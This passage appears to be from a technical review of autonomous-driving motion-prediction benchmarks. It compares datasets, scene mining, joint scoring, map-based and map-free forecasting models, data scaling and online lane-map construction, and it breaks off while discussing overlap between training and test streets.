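| Dataset | Released | Hours | Area | Observed | Predicted | Positions per second | Classes to predict | Source of tracks |
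|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2019 | 320 | 2 cities | 2 s | 3 s | 10 | 1 | Tracking software |
| nuScenes | 2019 (task 2020) | 5.5 | 2 cities | Up to 2 s | 6 s | 2 | 1 | Human annotators |
| Lyft Level 5 | 2020 | 1,118 | One 10.9 km route | Not fixed | 5 s | 10 | 3 | Onboard software |
| Waymo Open Motion | 2021 | 574 | 6 cities, 1,750 km | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | 3 | Auto-labelling |
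| Shifts | 2021 | 1,667 | 6 places | 5 s | 5 s | 5 | 1 | Onboard software |
| Argoverse 2 | 2022 | 763 | 6 cities, 2,220 km | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | 5 | Tracking software |

Larger datasets do not necessarily have longer forecast horizons. nuScenes is by far the smallest of these datasets, but its horizon is longer than that of Shifts, which has about 300 times as many hours. The length of the clips sets an upper limit, and the organisers chose the horizon within it. Lyft's 25-second scenes, for instance, would have allowed a much longer task than 5 seconds.

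*Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) reports that before nuScenes and Argoverse, public recordings suitable for prediction were small or covered only motorways, so many researchers tested on private data. In the nuScenes task, a model is given the map and at most 2 seconds of a vehicle's past, and predicts 12 positions over the next 6 seconds, according to *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022).

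The strength of nuScenes is the quality of its tracks. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that the nuScenes team checked the position and heading of every box after the labelling company's quality control, and also watched a video of each scene to find missing objects.

The weakness of nuScenes is that its examples repeat much of the same driving. *ITPNet* (2024) counts 49,787 examples of 8 seconds each, a total of 110 hours drawn from 5.5 hours of recordings. Ettinger and colleagues count only about 4,300 distinct tracks of moving vehicles. If the two counts cover the same vehicles, each vehicle appears in about a dozen overlapping examples on average.

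Twenty cars recorded the Lyft Level 5 dataset between October 2019 and March 2020 on a single suburban route in Palo Alto, always between 8 am and 4 pm. They drove 26,344 km, enough to cover the route about 2,400 times. Houston and colleagues report 170,000 scenes, but their training, validation and test sets add up to about 161,000, which matches the dataset's 1,118 hours. Cars make up 92% of the labelled objects, pedestrians 6% and cyclists under 2%.

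Houston and colleagues chose a single route because they expected the first robotaxis to serve a few busy routes, where a developer can study the risks closely. They also published an aerial photograph of 74 km² around the route so that researchers could try to predict traffic without a lane map. Each recording car contributed to only one of the three sets, but all the cars drove the same streets. A good score therefore shows that a model has learned this route, but is little evidence that it would predict traffic well elsewhere.

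Waymo released its Open Motion dataset in March 2021, with 103,354 scenes of 20 seconds from six American cities. The map records lane centres, lane boundaries and their markings, road edges, stop signs, crossings and speed bumps. It also gives the state of each traffic signal over time and the lanes it controls. Signals matter more in 8-second forecasts than in 3-second ones because more cars reach a signal within 8 seconds.

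Waymo cut the scenes into 9.1-second windows. *MotionLM* (2023) counts 1.1 million examples of about that length, which would total 2,750 hours if they did not overlap. Models predict the paths of up to eight objects per window, including two of each class where possible. About 57% of the scenes contain a pedestrian, but only 16% contain a cyclist. Waymo split the scenes into training, validation and test sets by recording date and vehicle, so streets in the test set can also appear in the training set.

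*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's cars. The scenes come from Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Modiin and Tel Aviv in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States, but 85% are from Moscow. The dataset covers difficult conditions well, with about 550 hours of night driving, compared with 39 minutes in nuScenes, and 116 hours of snow.

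Shifts contains tracks and maps but no camera or lidar data, so researchers can use it to study how people drive in snow but not how snow affects a detector. Some tracks have gaps, and a vehicle's recorded heading can be reversed. Only vehicles with a complete 5-second future track count towards the score.

Yandex designed the dataset to test models in unfamiliar conditions. The standard training set is limited to 388,406 scenes (1,079 hours) recorded in Moscow without rain or snow, while part of the test set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

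Argo AI recorded its second dataset, Argoverse 2, in 2020 and 2021 in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. Its 250,000 scenes last 11 seconds each. The map now includes 3D lane boundaries, pedestrian crossings and the type of each painted line, but not traffic signals. According to Argoverse's user guide, such details help with prediction because, for example, drivers are more likely to change lanes across a dashed line and pedestrians are more likely to cross at a crossing.

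Each scene has its own map, so the maps for two recordings of the same junction can show different lanes if the road changed between them. The tracks now include headings and speeds, but still not object sizes.

The five moving classes are vehicles, pedestrians, buses, cyclists and motorcyclists. One test by Wilson and colleagues on the preliminary version included 8,713 vehicles, 677 pedestrians, 439 buses, 87 cyclists and 39 motorcyclists. One badly predicted motorcyclist changes the miss rate for that class by 2.6 percentage points, so small differences between models on the rare classes mean little.

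### How companies choose the scenes

Waymo and Argo AI searched their recordings for difficult moments. Waymo's engineers wrote simple tests, such as whether a vehicle changed lanes or whether two road users crossed paths within a certain time. They combined these tests into database queries for merges, lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, close passes and hard acceleration. They ran the queries on a collection orders of magnitude larger than the published dataset.

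In each scene, the interaction happens about 10 seconds after the start. The windows for testing interactions begin 4, 5 or 6 seconds into the scene, and the forecast starts a second later. The interaction is therefore 3 to 5 seconds ahead, so a 3-second forecast would barely reach it.

For Argoverse 2, Argo AI scored every track, as it had for Argoverse 1, but now on five criteria: the type of road user, the sharpness of its turns and speed changes, the complexity of the lanes, the density of traffic around it and whether it crossed the recording car's intended route. The highest-scoring track that was visible for all 11 seconds became the scene's main subject. The forecasting model WIMP missed more often on tracks with higher scores, so the criteria identify harder cases.

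For Shifts, Yandex favoured scenes in which its own prediction software had made mistakes, and added more from places where its cars seldom drove. Wilson and colleagues list Shifts as not mined for interesting scenes, which conflicts with this description. Scenes that were hard for Yandex's software may be easier for a different model to predict.

This selection distorts the frequencies that a model learns. Suppose one car in ten turns at a junction, and the search selects cars that turn at five times the rate of other cars. Turning cars then make up 36% of the dataset, and a model trained on it will predict far too many turns on an ordinary drive. The problem is harder to correct than a shortage of night scenes, because the companies chose the scenes partly by what happened after the moment of prediction.

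Requiring full visibility adds another bias. If the recording car and an oncoming one both drive at 50 km/h, their relative position changes by more than 300 m in 11 seconds. Few such cars can stay in view that long, so the main subjects in Argoverse 2 probably include too many vehicles that are slow or travel with the recording car.

Forecasts that assume constant speed have an average error of 11.0 m over 8 seconds on Waymo's standard validation set and 7.75 m over 6 seconds on Argoverse 2, which shows how unusual the chosen vehicles are.

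### Scoring several road users together

Most earlier tasks scored each road user separately, which can reward forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose cars A and B reach a merge together and one must yield. A model predicts one future in which both go first and another in which both yield. If A actually goes first and B yields, each car's true path appears in one of the two futures. Separate scoring therefore gives an error of zero, even though the cars collide in the first future and neither moves ahead in the second.

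Joint scoring requires a single future to be right for everyone in it. Ettinger and colleagues define the joint error for A road users over T time steps as

joint minADE = min over k of (1/AT) Σₐ Σₜ ‖ŝₐ,ₜ − sₐ,ₜᵏ‖

where ŝₐ,ₜ is the true position of road user a at time t, and sₐ,ₜᵏ is its position in the k-th predicted future. In the merging example, each future gets one of the two cars wrong. If going first and yielding end 12 m apart, the joint final error is 6 m instead of zero.

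In Waymo's Interaction Prediction challenge, a model submits up to six joint futures for two road users. The prediction counts as a miss unless at least one future places both close enough to their true positions. At 8 seconds, a fast vehicle may be up to 6 m off along its direction of travel and 3 m to the side. At 3 seconds, the limits are 2 m and 1 m. Waymo halves all these limits for very slow road users. The limits grow roughly in proportion to time, but the error from misjudged braking grows with the square of time, so misses remain more common at longer horizons.

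Waymo's main ranking uses a form of average precision that treats each predicted future like a detection and counts it as correct if it falls within the miss limits. Waymo computes the score separately for eight path shapes, including straight, left turn and U-turn, and averages the results, so rare U-turns count as much as straight driving. The version used for ranking is called Soft mAP because it does not penalize additional correct predictions.

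Another measure, the overlap rate, is how often the most confident forecast puts one road user on top of another. A simple model that ignored other traffic had an overlap rate of 27.9% for vehicles in Waymo's standard validation set and 36.3% in the interactive one.

Ettinger and colleagues also checked whether the pairs they had found influence each other. They compared a model's forecasts for one road user with and without information about what the other would do, and measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero if the two forecasts are identical. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of the pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard set.

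Training a model on joint futures helped only at longer horizons. The jointly trained model had the same joint error over 3 seconds as a model trained on separate paths (0.65 m), but its error was slightly lower over 5 seconds (1.59 against 1.66 m) and 8% lower over 8 seconds (3.81 against 4.16 m). This makes sense if one driver's choice takes a few seconds to affect the other's position. The evidence comes from one simple network that didn't use a map.

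### Why Argo AI wanted moderate difficulty

Argo AI had run three prediction competitions on Argoverse 1, with more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams. The best minFDE improved quickly at first but hardly changed after early 2020. Wilson and colleagues concluded that a benchmark needs a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, hard enough to separate good methods from better ones but not so hard that progress stops. They doubled the forecast horizon from 3 to 6 seconds and raised the number of classes from one to five, but let models observe 5 seconds of past motion instead of 2. They suggested that later editions could shorten the observation and extend the forecast.

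The results suggest that the difficulty of Argoverse 2 was well chosen. With six guesses, WIMP missed 12% of the time on Argoverse 1 but 42% of the time on vehicles in the preliminary Argoverse 2. By December 2022, nine months after the public release, the best leaderboard entries missed 17% of the time and had a minFDE of 1.34 m. Their 6-second forecasts were almost as accurate as WIMP's 3-second forecasts on Argoverse 1, although the scenes differ.

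Argo AI also kept Argoverse 2's motion dataset small enough for university groups. It is a 58 GB download, while Waymo's is 1.4 TB. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of the first Argoverse's popularity to its ease of use. In August 2021, the first Argoverse leaderboard had 194 public entries, compared with 23 for Waymo and 3 for Shifts, but Argoverse had been out for two years longer.

### The challenges in 2025 and 2026

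Waymo (2025) announced its sixth round of challenges in March 2025 and reported that more than 53,000 researchers had used its datasets. According to Waymo, the four challenges covered interaction prediction, simulated traffic, scenario generation and end-to-end driving from cameras, and closed on 22 May. They did not include the single-vehicle task, but Waymo's *Motion Prediction* leaderboard still accepts entries, at most three every 30 days.

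Two of the four challenges went beyond forecasting. In Waymo's Scenario Generation challenge, a model produces 32 simulated versions of each scene. The score depends on how probable the real traffic's movements, interactions and use of the road are, given those simulations. A model can score well by producing realistic traffic, even if it doesn't place any particular car correctly.

Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* page invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

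Wilson and colleagues set up a public forecasting leaderboard for Argoverse 2, and its 2022 competition took place at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Researchers still use the older data too. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise unfamiliar driving situations, using Shifts for changes of place and weather and Argoverse 1 for unusual driving behaviour.

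## How prediction models used lane graphs and more data

The first models to use the Argoverse lane map kept more of their predicted paths on the road, but they were often less accurate than models without it. Errors then fell quickly between 2020 and 2023, while researchers changed how networks process the map, designed better ways of generating paths and trained on more driving data. Separating the contributions of maps and data requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

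### From a drawn image to line segments

Until 2020, most learned prediction models drew the scene as an image from above, with lanes and vehicles in different colours, and processed it with a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches. This method suits roads badly because where a car goes in the next few seconds depends on a long, narrow strip of lane, and a network that covers enough of the strip also processes everything on either side. The image also shows lanes with opposite directions of travel side by side, although traffic can't normally move from one to the other.

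*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), from Waymo and Google, works directly with lines instead of drawing the scene as an image. It cuts every lane boundary, crossing and past track into short straight pieces and describes each piece by its start, its end, its type and the line it belongs to. The network combines the pieces of each line into one summary. It then updates each summary through attention, calculating how relevant the other lines are and mixing in their features in proportion. A single attention step can add information from a turning lane 60 m away to the summary of a car's track. The last layer computes the car's future positions from that summary.

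To compare the two kinds of input, Gao and colleagues gave an image network the same map features as VectorNet. On the Argoverse validation set, the best image network was off by 4.49 m after 3 seconds, compared with 3.84 m for VectorNet. Training VectorNet to also reconstruct hidden lines reduced its error to 3.67 m. On Waymo's private collection of 2.2 million training tracks, which has an ordinary mix of driving, VectorNet with this extra training only tied with the image network at 1.00 m. The private collection contains many stationary vehicles, which are easy for either network to predict, so VectorNet's gain in accuracy seems to come from the difficult cases that Argoverse selects. VectorNet needed much less computation in both tests, about a ninth as much even for a scene with 30 vehicles to predict.

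VectorNet lets every line attend to every other and doesn't use the links between lanes. LaneGCN does. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, describe how it turns each piece of a centreline into a node with up to four kinds of neighbour: the piece before it, the piece after it, and the nearest pieces of the lanes to the left and right. Its basic layer is

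Y = XW₀ + Σᵢ AᵢXWᵢ

X holds the current features of all the pieces, one row per piece, and Y holds the updated features. Aᵢ is a table of ones and zeros that marks which pieces are neighbours of kind i, and the W terms are learned weights. Since each kind of neighbour has its own weights, the network can treat the road ahead differently from the lane alongside. The full layer also links pieces 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places apart along the lane. With pieces 2 m long, a single layer would reach 64 m.

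The model also adds traffic to the same graph. It passes each vehicle's features to lane pieces within 7 m, spreads them along the lanes, and then gives each vehicle the resulting features from pieces within 6 m. A stopped lorry can therefore affect the forecast for a car 50 m behind it in the same lane. Finally, the model passes information directly between vehicles up to 100 m apart.

### With and without the map

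Both teams retrained their models with parts of the input removed. The errors below are for Argoverse 1 after 3 seconds, and VectorNet was trained without the extra exercise.

| Input | VectorNet, one guess | LaneGCN, one guess | LaneGCN, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own past | 5.24 m | 4.38 m | 1.66 m |
| Own past and other traffic | Not tested | 3.61 m | 1.29 m |
| Own past and map | 3.94 m | 3.52 m | 1.23 m |
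| Own past, map and traffic | 3.84 m | 2.97 m | 1.08 m |

Adding only the map lowered the single-guess error by 25% for VectorNet and 20% for LaneGCN. These gains are large, but the baselines make the map look more useful than it is. VectorNet without any context did worse than the plain recurrent network in the first Argoverse paper, which had an error of just under 5 m on the harder test set. For LaneGCN, adding only other traffic helped nearly as much as adding only the map. With traffic already included, adding the map lowered the best-of-six error by 16%. The two inputs probably overlap because the paths of other cars show where the lanes are.

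A network also has to process the map well to benefit from it. Liang and colleagues tested a version that used the map and the traffic on it, but with an ordinary graph layer, which treats all neighbours alike. Its best-of-six error was 1.41 m, worse than the 1.29 m of the version with no map, although the comparison isn't perfectly clean because only the mapless version had the direct exchange between vehicles. Distinguishing between kinds of neighbour, adding longer links and making the network easier to train reduced the error to 1.10 m with the same map.

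In VectorNet's results on Argoverse, the map reduced the forecast error by 26% after 1 second, 27% after 2 and 25% after 3. On Waymo's private data, the reduction shrank from 26% to 14% as the horizon grew. If maps made long forecasts possible, they should help more at longer horizons, but 3 seconds may be too short to see the effect because many cars haven't yet reached the next junction.

### Transformers and candidate paths

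Most later models are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) compared processing the road, the traffic lights and the tracks separately with mixing them from the start. Separate processing worked best when the network had to produce a prediction within 16 milliseconds. The choice hardly mattered in larger networks, which suggests that map-specific engineering matters less as networks grow.

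MTR, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, starts with 64 typical endpoints, found by clustering the endpoints of real paths in the training data. Shi, Jiang and colleagues describe how the network turns each endpoint into a candidate path in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*. In each of six rounds, the network looks up the 128 map lines closest to the candidate and corrects the path. It then keeps the six most probable candidates whose endpoints are more than 2.5 m apart.

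Giving MTR a larger piece of the map helped little. Raising the number of map lines around the vehicle from 256 to 768 lowered the final error by 1%, and raising it further to 1,024 increased the error slightly.

MTR uses the same 64 endpoints in every scene, regardless of the road layout. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) generates them from the scene instead. Forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists improved too, although those classes didn't use the new endpoints directly. MTR also encodes the whole scene again for every road user it predicts. QCNet (2023) avoids this by describing each lane and road user in its own frame of reference, so one encoding works for all of them.

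### Motion as a sequence of tokens

*MotionLM* predicts the next small movement in driving from the movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words so far.

1. An encoder converts the past second of tracks, the lanes and the traffic lights into a list of features.
2. For each car, a decoder gives a probability to each of 169 tokens. A token combines one of 13 changes in forward movement with one of 13 changes in sideways movement, compared with the previous half second. A has just moved 5 m. If one unit of change is 25 cm, "no change" moves it another 5 m and "four units less" moves it 4 m.
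3. The program draws one token at random for each car, according to the probabilities. Say A draws "four units less" and B "no change". The decoder takes both choices into account before the next draw, so B can respond to A's braking half a second later.
4. Sixteen draws make an 8-second future for both cars. If A keeps drawing the same token, it moves 4, 3, 2 and 1 m and stops after 10 m.
5. The program repeats this 512 times and groups similar futures. If A yields in 320 of them and these form one group, that group gets a weight of about 0.63. The output is K = 6 joint futures with weights.

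The half-second interval roughly matches human reaction times. When the decoder predicted each car's motion without access to the other cars' tokens, predicted road users overlapped in 4.0% of cases on the validation set, compared with 2.9% with access. SMART (2024) extends the approach by turning the map into tokens as well.

### Scores on one test

All models on the Waymo Open Motion test set predict the motion of the same vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists from one second of observation. The scores below, taken from tables by Shi and colleagues and in *MotionLM*, allow six guesses and are averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. MotionCNN uses drawn images as input, while DenseTNT, SceneTransformer and MultiPath++ adopted VectorNet's line segments.

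| Model | Year | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | 2021 | 1.49 m | 20.9% |
| DenseTNT | 2021 | 1.55 m | 15.7% |
| SceneTransformer | 2022 | 1.21 m | 15.6% |
| MTR | 2022 | 1.22 m | 13.5% |
| MultiPath++ | 2022 | 1.16 m | 13.4% |
| Wayformer | 2022 | 1.13 m | 12.3% |
| MTR, several variants combined | 2022 | 1.13 m | 11.6% |
| MotionLM | 2023 | 1.12 m | 10.6% |

The miss rate halved in two years without any change in the dataset or its map, so better methods must account for nearly all of the drop. Part of the gain comes from combining several trained networks, as MultiPath++, the last MTR entry and MotionLM do. Progress was just as large for interacting pairs, which are scored jointly, with the miss rate falling from 77.5% for Waymo's original baseline to 41.2% for MotionLM.

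### What other datasets add

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues at EPFL and Valeo.ai, 2024) converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion to one format. It cut every example to 2 seconds of past and 6 of future, kept only vehicles as targets and gave all the maps the same resolution. It then trained MTR on each dataset separately and on all three together. The score, where lower is better, is minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to its best path. If that path ends 2 m off and had a probability of 0.5, the score is 2.25.

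| Trained on | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each model trained on a single dataset did far worse on the other datasets than on its own. Training on all three lowered the nuScenes score (lower is better) by 21%, enough for first place on its leaderboard at the time, and slightly improved results on Argoverse 2. It did not improve results on Waymo, where the other two datasets added only 12% more paths.

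A network needs enough capacity to benefit from more data. AutoBot has 1.5 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), compared with 60 million for MTR. It improved by only 9% on nuScenes and got slightly worse on Argoverse 2.

Waymo's data transfer best, and not only because the dataset is larger. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot separately on 30,000 paths from each dataset, Waymo's gave the best average over the three tests. Turns make up about twice as large a share of Waymo's paths as of the other datasets' paths. Combining the three samples tripled the data but improved each test by only 3 or 4%. With the full Argoverse 2 and Waymo sets, each doubling of the data improved AutoBot's score by 4 to 5% when the extra data came from the same dataset, and by about 2% when it came from the others. Waymo's detectors had similarly done better when trained on local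 scenes.

The combined data helped most with rare manoeuvres. On nuScenes, MTR's score improved from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. Predictions for stationary vehicles got slightly worse, according to the table by Feng and colleagues, although their text says every type of path improved. In the hardest cases, where a simple extrapolation of past motion ends up 50 m or more from the truth, the score barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20.

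Differences in how companies label data could explain part of the poor transfer, so the team also tested AutoBot within nuPlan, a planning dataset from the makers of nuScenes. With 10,000 examples per city, a model trained on Pittsburgh data scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. A model trained on data from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

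### Waymo's 447,000 hours

Waymo has also studied the effect of more data, at a scale no public dataset allows. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as Waymo Open Motion. They trained 84 versions of a MotionLM-like network, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Each version takes in 5 seconds of driving and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users.

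They measured the training loss, which is low when the network gives the real next movement a high probability, and fitted it to the amount of computation C:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows, but the loss cannot fall below L∞. If b were −0.1, ten times the computation would remove 21% of the loss above L∞. For a given budget, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, so they need much more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful.

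The floor could mean that traffic is inherently unpredictable beyond some point, but it may also result from limitations in the data. The team cut its 541 million examples from 30-second clips, starting a new 16-second example every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. The networks also received only a basic description of the scene, without images.

Distance errors such as minADE fell along with the loss, but the team warns that its range of budgets is too narrow to establish a law for them. In another experiment, the team removed the recording car's path from the training data. Ten miles of observing other road users was as useful for training the network to model the recording car's driving as 2 to 3 miles of that car's own driving.

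A 2024 study cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained end-to-end models on up to 30,000 hours of data and found that adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) trained a token-based model on Waymo Open Motion and found clear gains from larger networks once there was enough training data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises earlier work for not separating types of manoeuvre and network sizes when measuring the effect of data.

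### Separating the causes

Waymo's scaling curve can't show what data alone achieved, because the networks grew with the data. Some smaller experiments changed only one factor.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Error before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: none, then lane graph | LaneGCN's data and traffic input | 1.29 to 1.08 m | 16% |
| Architecture: image network, then VectorNet | Map content and data | 4.49 to 3.84 m | 14% |
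| Architecture: plain path generator, then MTR's | Map, encoder and a fifth of Waymo's training data | 1.48 to 1.37 m | 8% |
| Data: a fifth of Waymo's training data, then all of it | MTR and its map | 1.37 to 1.23 m | 11% |

The two MTR experiments used the same validation set, so their results can be compared directly. Training on five times the data reduced the final error somewhat more than the better path generator did. But the generator raised mean average precision, which Waymo uses for ranking, by 8.0 points, compared with 7.3 for the extra data. Shi and colleagues sampled the smaller training set, a fifth of the data, evenly, so it would have already included examples from most of the recordings. The extra data therefore probably added less variety than a fivefold increase suggests.

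None of these experiments tests the popular claim directly. A direct test would train the same network with and without a map, on small and large datasets, to predict both 3 and 8 seconds ahead. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that maps and more data each lowered errors by roughly a tenth to a sixth for networks able to use them.

### Predicting without a stored map

Lane maps cost a lot to make and go out of date, so some recent models do without them. The simplest use only vehicle tracks. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out that such a model must work out from past movement alone what each vehicle is doing and how vehicles affect each other. LaneGCN's error was 19% higher without the map, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. The loss is probably greater at an empty junction, where there are no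 tracks from other cars to indicate the possible routes.

*BEVTraj* (2025) replaces the map with bird's-eye-view features from the car's sensors, which can show road edges and a junction's layout even without traffic. According to *SIPTraj* (2026), earlier models of this kind extract the same features for every road user and add them too late, whereas a lane map shows which part of the road matters to which vehicle. A compromise is to predict the lane map while driving. The end-to-end models trained on 30,000 hours of data do this alongside forecasting and planning.

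Relying on sensors instead of a map becomes a bigger disadvantage as the forecast horizon grows. The nuScenes lidar reaches about 70 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 5 seconds. A stored map includes the road beyond that range and behind a parked lorry, which a map-free model has to infer. Models that learn from sensor data also can't train on datasets that lack it, such as Shifts.

### Lower error and safer plans

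A smaller displacement error doesn't always make a forecast more useful for planning. Two forecasts can each misplace a pedestrian by 1 m, one further along the pavement and the other into the road, but only the second would make the car brake.

*MotionLM* describes a case in which the more accurate forecast is more dangerous. It predicted one road user's motion while fixing another's path. Giving the model the whole fixed path in advance, instead of step by step, lowered minFDE from 1.20 to 1.18 m. But suppose a self-driving car is waiting behind another car and considers moving off. In the recordings, a car usually moves off after the car in front has left, so the model given the whole path predicts that the car in front will drive away, and the plan looks safe. In reality, moving off doesn't make the car in front leave, and the self-driving car would hit it.

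Baniodeh and colleagues cite seven earlier studies in which better open-loop scores didn't lead to better closed-loop driving. They argue that those studies compared models that differed in many ways. They tested their own series of networks in simulation, after briefly retraining them to follow a route. In each 30-second run, some road users replayed their recorded paths and others reacted to the car. Failures declined with more computation, much as the loss did.

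This is good evidence that scaling up one design improves its driving in simulation. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The team reports only the total for both kinds of failure, so the improvement could come largely from the car matching the human driver's distance more closely.

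## Maps as something to predict: online mapping, test leakage and map change

In online map construction, a network draws a lane map from a car's sensors as it drives, so the car can do without a stored one. Training such a network takes sensor recordings paired with correct maps of the same places. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 already contained both, though the companies had published the maps as an input for tracking and prediction. Each recording gives the car's exact position, so a program can cut out the piece of map around the car at any moment and use it as the correct answer. This requires no new labelling, and even frames without labelled objects can serve as examples.

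Most of this research uses only three kinds of map element: lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The mapped area usually extends 30 m ahead of and behind the car and 15 m to each side. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 m in 2.2 seconds.

### From camera images to lines

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *HDMapNet*, set up the first benchmark for the task, on nuScenes. They wanted to reduce the human work of drawing and updating maps. They did not aim to replace city-wide maps, only to supply a local one for prediction and planning. HDMapNet works in four steps:

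1. An image network extracts features from the six camera images.
2. A second network learns how positions in each image correspond to positions on the ground. The known camera positions then determine where the features go in a single bird's-eye grid around the car.
3. For each grid cell, the model predicts whether it contains a divider, boundary or crossing, which other cells belong to the same line, and in which direction the line continues.
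4. A hand-written program groups the cells into lines and connects them into chains of points.

The model can also use lidar. Cameras gave more overlap between predicted and true cells for lane dividers (40.6% against 26.7%), while lidar gave more for road boundaries (44.6% against 39.5%). This makes sense because a kerb has height and paint doesn't. Using both raised the overlap across all classes from 32.9% with cameras alone to 44.5%. The learned second step mattered much less, as a version that assumed flat ground instead reached 32.4% with cameras.

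### Measuring the distance between two lines

Lines need a different matching rule from boxes, because two thin lines can run side by side without overlapping at all. Li and colleagues used the Chamfer distance, which treats each line as a set of points. In one direction, it is

d(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ min_b ‖a − b‖

The measure combines the average distance from each point on line A to the nearest point on line B with the same average from B to A.

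Suppose a lane divider runs straight ahead for 20 m, with a point every 5 m. A network places it 30 cm too far left and stops after 15 m. Each of the four predicted points is 0.3 m from a true one, so the average distance from predicted to true points is 0.3 m. Four of the five true points are 0.3 m from a predicted one, but the last is 5 m away. The average distance from true to predicted points is therefore 1.24 m, mostly because of the missing end.

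The formula in *HDMapNet* adds the two averages, giving 1.54 m, but the caption of its results table describes their mean, 0.77 m. Later benchmarks compute average precision at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and take the mean. The example line counts as found at two of the three thresholds if the distance is the mean, and at none if it is the sum. mAP is the mean of the resulting average precisions over the three kinds of map element.

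### Predicting whole lines and remembering them

Later models dropped the hand-written program. VectorMapNet uses a transformer to output the points of each line one after another, while MapTR outputs them all at once and runs about three times as fast. MapTR also accepts the points in any equivalent order during training. A lane divider is the same line from either end, and the four corners of a crossing can be listed in eight ways, so training on one fixed order would penalize a network for a perfect line listed backwards. Accepting every equivalent order makes training more stable, according to *Learning Global Representation from Queries for Vectorized HD Map Construction* (2025). *MapNeXt* (2024) suggests that MapTR also succeeds because the equivalent orders act as additional labels and give the network more to learn from.

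These models predict the map separately for each frame, so they can miss a junction when a passing truck blocks the view. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds memory by carrying the bird's-eye grid and the 33 most confident lines over to the next frame, adjusted for the car's motion. In one of the paper's examples, a white truck hides a side road on the left. The model without memory misses the junction, but the model with memory still draws it because the road was visible a moment earlier.

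Larger input images improved mAP more than memory did, though. On Argoverse 2, with a map reaching 50 m ahead, adding memory raised mAP from 41.7 to 46.1, and enlarging the images then raised it to 51.2.

*MapTracker* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats mapping as a tracking problem. Its model gives each line an identity and stores the last 20 frames. At each step it uses the four stored frames recorded closest to 1, 5, 10 and 15 m from the car's current position. Spacing them by distance avoids filling the memory with identical views while the car waits at a light.

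MapTracker also introduced a stricter score, which rejects a correct line if the model got the same line wrong earlier in the scene. On nuScenes, MapTracker scored 76.1 on the ordinary score and 69.1 on the stricter one, compared with 70.4 and 56.4 for StreamMapNet. Consistency helps a planner because a lane edge that jumps between frames can make the car steer back and forth. MapTracker still can't handle lines that split or merge as the car moves.

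The scores below are for models using camera input on the official nuScenes split. The first two come from *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) and the others from Chen and colleagues. The last two models used slightly cleaner map labels.

| Model | How it produces the map | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| HDMapNet | Classifies grid cells, then joins them by rules | 23.0 |
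| VectorMapNet | Predicts the points of a line in turn | 40.9 |
| MapTR | Predicts all points at once | 58.7 |
| MapTRv2 | Adds depth and segmentation as training tasks | 68.7 |
| StreamMapNet | Remembers earlier frames | 69.1 |
| MapTracker | Tracks each line through stored frames | 74.7 |

### Most test streets were also training streets

nuScenes and Argoverse 2 put each scene entirely into one set, but several scenes can show the same street. This does little harm in object detection, because the cars and pedestrians will be different on the next drive. The road will be the same. A network can therefore recognise a building from the training data and recall the map that goes with it.

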